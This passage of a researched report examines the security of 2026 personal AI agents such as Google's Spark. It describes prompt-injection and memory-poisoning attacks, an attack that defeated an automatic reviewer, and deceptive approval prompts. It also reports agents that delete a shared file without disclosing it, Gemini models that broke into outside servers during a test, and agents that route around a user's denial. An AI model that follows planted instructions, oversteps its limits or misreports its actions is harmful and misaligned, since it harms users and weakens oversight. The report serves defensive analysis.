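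Wang and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker alters those files. They connected OpenClaw to real Gmail and Stripe accounts and, with four models, tried to cause 12 harmful outcomes, such as an unauthorised refund or a leak of financial data. In the first session they planted something false, such as a note in the agent's memory that made refunds look routine. In a later session they sent a request meant to trigger the harm. When nothing had been planted, the agent took the harmful action without asking in 24.6% of cases. False memories raised this to 74.4%, harmful skills to 68.3%, and changes to the files that define the agent's character and rules to 64.3%. False memories raised the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, from 10.0% to 44.2%.

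These rates apply only once the attacker's message has reached the agent, and security researchers wrote each case by hand, so a random scam email would succeed much less often. More worryingly, the agents saved false memories in at least 87.5% of attempts with every model, which means a bad instruction could do damage weeks after the email that carried it.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested attacks in which the attacker controls only something the agent reads. It ran OpenClaw on a rented server with a cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited balance and test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram. Each of five models faced 169 attacks, and the success rate ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% depending on the model.

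Whether an attack succeeded depended more on the channel it came through than on the model. The 15 attacks through group chats succeeded against every model. The best model failed 18 times in all, so it must have failed against only about three of the other 154 attacks, or 2%. OpenClaw's harness seems to have passed messages from anyone in the group to the model in a format normally used for instructions. A better model can't easily correct for that. The harness has to label the messages properly, and until it does, owners should keep the agent out of groups with people they don't trust.

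Versions of OpenClaw from other developers also differ widely in how well they resist attacks. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenClaw, 16% against MaxClaw and 55% against QClaw. All three studies date from spring 2026 and used models that are now old, so their percentages are poor estimates of today's risk. But the weaknesses they found in files, skills and chat channels remain when the user switches models.

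### Disclosed flaws in Gemini and Copilot

Google's and Microsoft's assistants had similar flaws before either company released its 2026 agents. In August 2025 the security firm SafeBreach showed that a calendar invitation with instructions in its title could take over Gemini. According to the Tom's Guide article *Google Calendar bug uses Gemini to take over smart home devices*, the researchers could extract email content, track the victim's location and control smart home devices. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could leak data without the victim doing anything. SC Media compares it with GeminiJack, a flaw in Gemini Enterprise that Google has since addressed.

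SafeBreach reported another Gemini flaw to Google in the same month, but it became public only in June 2026 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*). *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (IT之家, 2026) explains that an attacker could word a phone notification so that the user thought they were answering a harmless question, while Gemini took their "yes" as approval for something else. For example, Gemini skipped the text of links when it read a message aloud, so the user might never hear the real question. The researchers could operate smart home devices and change phone numbers in the victim's contacts. Google reduced the risk in mid-November 2025 by improving the classifiers that screen content.

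This flaw is especially relevant to Spark, although it wasn't found there. The attackers used the confirmation itself, which Google relies on to stop unwanted purchases and messages.

No confirmed case of Spark leaking a user's mail or spending money without permission seems to have become public by early December 2026. OECD's *Google's Gemini Spark Leak Raises Privacy and Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, listed Spark as a hazard four days before its launch and recorded no harm. The lack of confirmed cases is mildly reassuring, but only paying subscribers could use Spark until 17 November, and a victim may never connect a leaked document with an email that the agent read.

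A more dramatic failure involved Gemini models but no personal agent. In May 2026, while the security firm Irregular was testing their hacking skills, the models got onto the open web and broke into three companies' servers. The test was apparently set up incorrectly. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reported Google's confirmation of the incident in September and wrote that Gemini reportedly took no information.

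### When everyone has their own agent

An agent can also cause trouble by serving its user too narrowly. Suppose eight friends each ask their own agent to help with one shared dinner order. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested situations like this by comparing a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents that each served one person and could message one another. The study used five models and 77 scenarios, usually running each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

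The single agent did better in all four of the settings they tried. The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them, as a share of the best possible outcome or of patients handled successfully, were:

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for software changes | 92% | 81% |
| Patients needing urgent clinic appointments | 84% | 71% |

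In the fourth setting, the closest to ordinary use, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people shared a food order or a holiday booking, and one person made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams.

The usual problem was that the ordering agent paid before reading its messages. In at least 94% of team runs, the request had been sent to that agent, but it was in the agent's prompt when it ordered in only 47 to 67%. Agents also overrode the request in most runs, for instance by removing the dish someone had asked for. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person.

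Another problem in large teams was that many agents did nothing. In the computing setting, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

Some of the fixes were simple. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders with software that blocked any agent from checking out while it had unread messages. With this rule, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without it. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the team's success rate to 95%, higher than the single agent's.

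The researchers built the scenarios to create conflicts, so the results don't show how often real groups would have this trouble. The scores also don't account for the privacy people lose when a single agent sees everybody's requests, including why one friend has to eat early. Separate agents are probably better for most groups, if the restaurant or booking site makes the agents read their messages before paying.

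### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Agents also sometimes take shortcuts that technically complete a task but defeat its purpose. On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often this happens in 25 scenarios. The tracker counts an agent as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

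| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan tested models, not Spark, which has its own harness and confirmation steps, so the table doesn't directly measure Spark's safety. Spark launched on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which isn't in the table; the last row is for a different Flash model. The row for Gemini 4 Hydrogen is more relevant, because the free version of Spark has used that model since November. Nobody knows, however, how closely the 25 scenarios resemble everyday household errands.

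The differences between the models are still too large to dismiss. A personal agent has many opportunities for this kind of shortcut. If a user asks for an empty inbox by Friday, the quickest way is to archive everything, including a letter from the tax office. A confirmation step would help only if the prompt named the letter, because "Archive 412 messages?" would seem to match what the user asked for.

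Google also had a much better model in Neon, which cheated less than half as often as Hydrogen. If the larger gap holds for errands, people on the free plan are getting a less careful agent than Google could offer, presumably because a free service for hundreds of millions of people needs a cheap model.

### How well the defences work

Companies first try to train their models to ignore planted instructions. On 7 October OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect ones, in which the attacker's instructions arrive inside other content. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, rightly treats the second number as the important one for agents, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 2.87% chance of success, 24 emails would give an attacker about an even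 chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, and other defences would have to fail too. Still, even a low success rate produces many successful attacks when many people try. In a public contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, about 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts worked, or 62,000 in total.

Google's recent models may be fairly resistant to planted text. PromptArmor describes *FrontierBreach*, its test built around office work, as the only known benchmark with attacks that succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a reason to make its attacks sound exceptional, but its claim also implies that the attacks in other known benchmarks had failed.

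A second defence is an automatic reviewer, a model that approves or stops the agent's actions. Anthropic's Claude Duet uses one, as does Claude Code, the program Claude Cowork grew out of. An outside firm hired by Anthropic tried 72 attack scenarios on Claude Code's automatic mode, ten times each, and none succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, then designed a new attack that worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. His web page led the agent through a series of reasonable steps that ended with it running the attacker's code, without ever telling the model to do anything harmful.

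Both results can be correct. Repeating 72 scenarios ten times shows that the outcome is stable, but it doesn't test any new kinds of attack. Even if the 72 had been a random sample of all possible attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with about 4% of attacks succeeding, and attackers deliberately look for what the test left out.

Isolation is the third defence. Google runs Spark's tasks on temporary virtual machines behind a gateway with rules against data leaks. Bansal argues in *Google's Gemini Spark Agent Raises Prompt Injection Risks at Enterprise Scale* that these measures protect the infrastructure but don't directly address prompt injection. This is mostly right. A temporary machine limits the damage a harmful program can do, but in the school example no harmful program runs. The agent sends an email, which it's meant to be able to do. The gateway might catch the doctor's letter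 if its rules classify such a letter as sensitive.

Using ordinary code to check each action before it runs has given better results. Zhao and colleagues combined a filter for incoming text with rules that allowed, blocked or referred each action to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this system stopped every attack in their test that would otherwise have succeeded, and interrupted only 1% of 899 harmless actions. They designed the rules with their own attacks in mind and warn against treating the result as a general guarantee. Meta's Sentinel, which guards Muse's connection to the internet, and the read-only tools of OpenAI's dots apply related ideas, but each would need its own test.

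Researchers have also tried to make some attacks impossible by design. The CaMeL system plans its steps from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside text, so an email can supply a date but can't add a step. James Peters-Gill and colleagues extended this to groups of agents. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports that no attack succeeded in one test, and that in another the system completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than a version that protected each agent separately. Some errands can't be planned in advance because the user asks the agent to follow outside text, as in "Do whatever the school asks in its latest email."

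Stricter protection can also remove the reason for having a personal agent. Wang and colleagues told OpenClaw to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. The success rate of attempts to plant content in those files fell from 87% to 5%, but the rate for legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to about 6%. The agent was safer mainly because it blocked nearly all changes.

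### Do people read what they approve?

These defences refer uncertain cases to the user, but someone who sees the same question 20 times a day may stop reading it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and concluded that their reliance on user approval creates a high risk of such fatigue. Often the only alternative the agents offered was an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over.

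Evidence supports the objection, though most of it comes from programmers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically because it would otherwise ask hundreds of questions per session. In 31, the question was too obscure to answer sensibly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so a company shouldn't treat them as a sign of growing trust and give the agent more freedom.

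Yan's experiment is the best evidence about people who don't work in software. In August 2026, 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participants had assigned, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve every action. A second answered only the questions that an automatic reviewer passed on. A third first set general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

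Participants who had to approve each action still allowed 40% of the unnecessary ones. About 88% allowed a phone call to the airport that they hadn't requested, which could seem helpful, but 35% also let the assistant read their bank transactions. They weren't worn out, since the whole session, including the questionnaires, took about 11 minutes.

Fewer questions didn't make people more careful either. The second group saw ten questions instead of 18 and approved 46% of the unnecessary actions. The third group saw about 11 and approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until later. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the groups aren't strictly comparable, but the results don't suggest that cutting the number of questions is enough.

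The objection is partly right, since fatigue probably gets worse over months and an 11-minute session can't measure that. But people also approve actions they shouldn't when they are fresh, because each action looks reasonable by itself and the question doesn't restate their original request.

Better questions might help with both problems. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that a bare "Allow this action?" doesn't give people enough information to decide, and that no product in use adjusts its questions to the size of the risk. For the school digest, the agent should ask only when the digest is about to go to a new address, and show the address and the full text. The parent would see that question perhaps twice a year and would have a reason to read it.

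*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route when a user denies a request, which is useful if the user objected to the method but alarming if they didn't want the task done at all. Spark has a similar problem. According to Google's help page, pressing "Stop" in Chrome's side panel ends the browsing there, but the agent may continue the task in its remote browser. To cancel the task, the user has to press a different "Stop" in Spark's own text box. A user alarmed by a mistake, such as the agent opening the wrong bank account, may not remember which button cancels the task.

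### Did competition shorten testing?

Google gave Spark to outside testers in the week of 19 May and to paying subscribers about a week later, which left very little time to find a subtle flaw. SafeBreach reported the notification problem in August 2025, and Google took until mid-November to reduce it. Google employees had already been testing Remy, which was very probably Spark, since at least early May, but nobody outside Google knows when they began or what their tests covered. If they had tested it for a year, a short outside trial would be reasonable.

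The order in which Google released features suggests some caution. It waited until November to let the agent make purchases and accept tasks by text and email, although rivals had offered similar features for months. It also limited the first release to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Anthropic similarly put Duet behind a waitlist. The cost of computing power could equally explain these decisions.

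The worry is still sensible, because companies under competitive pressure have a strong motive to release a product with known problems and fix it later. That spring, journalists reported pressure inside Google over coding tools, and in the autumn OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic announced always-on agents within seven weeks of one another. This doesn't show that any of them released a product with known problems, and the public record contains no example of a company cutting a planned safety test of a personal agent because a rival had launched one.

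Internal documents could show whether competition led companies to cut safety testing. The most direct evidence would be a dated test plan shortened after a competitor's announcement, or a record of managers waiving a safety requirement to keep a launch date. A list of unresolved flaws at release and testimony from the people who ran the tests would also help.

Outsiders could look for weaker signs of hurried testing by comparing how many serious flaws researchers found in each agent during its first three months, adjusting for the number of users and how hard researchers looked. They could also check whether the flaws were new or of types already public, such as the misleading confirmations that SafeBreach reported in 2025. A new kind of attack can get past careful testers, so hurried testing would be a much more likely explanation if a 2026 agent failed against an attack its maker had known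 about for a year.
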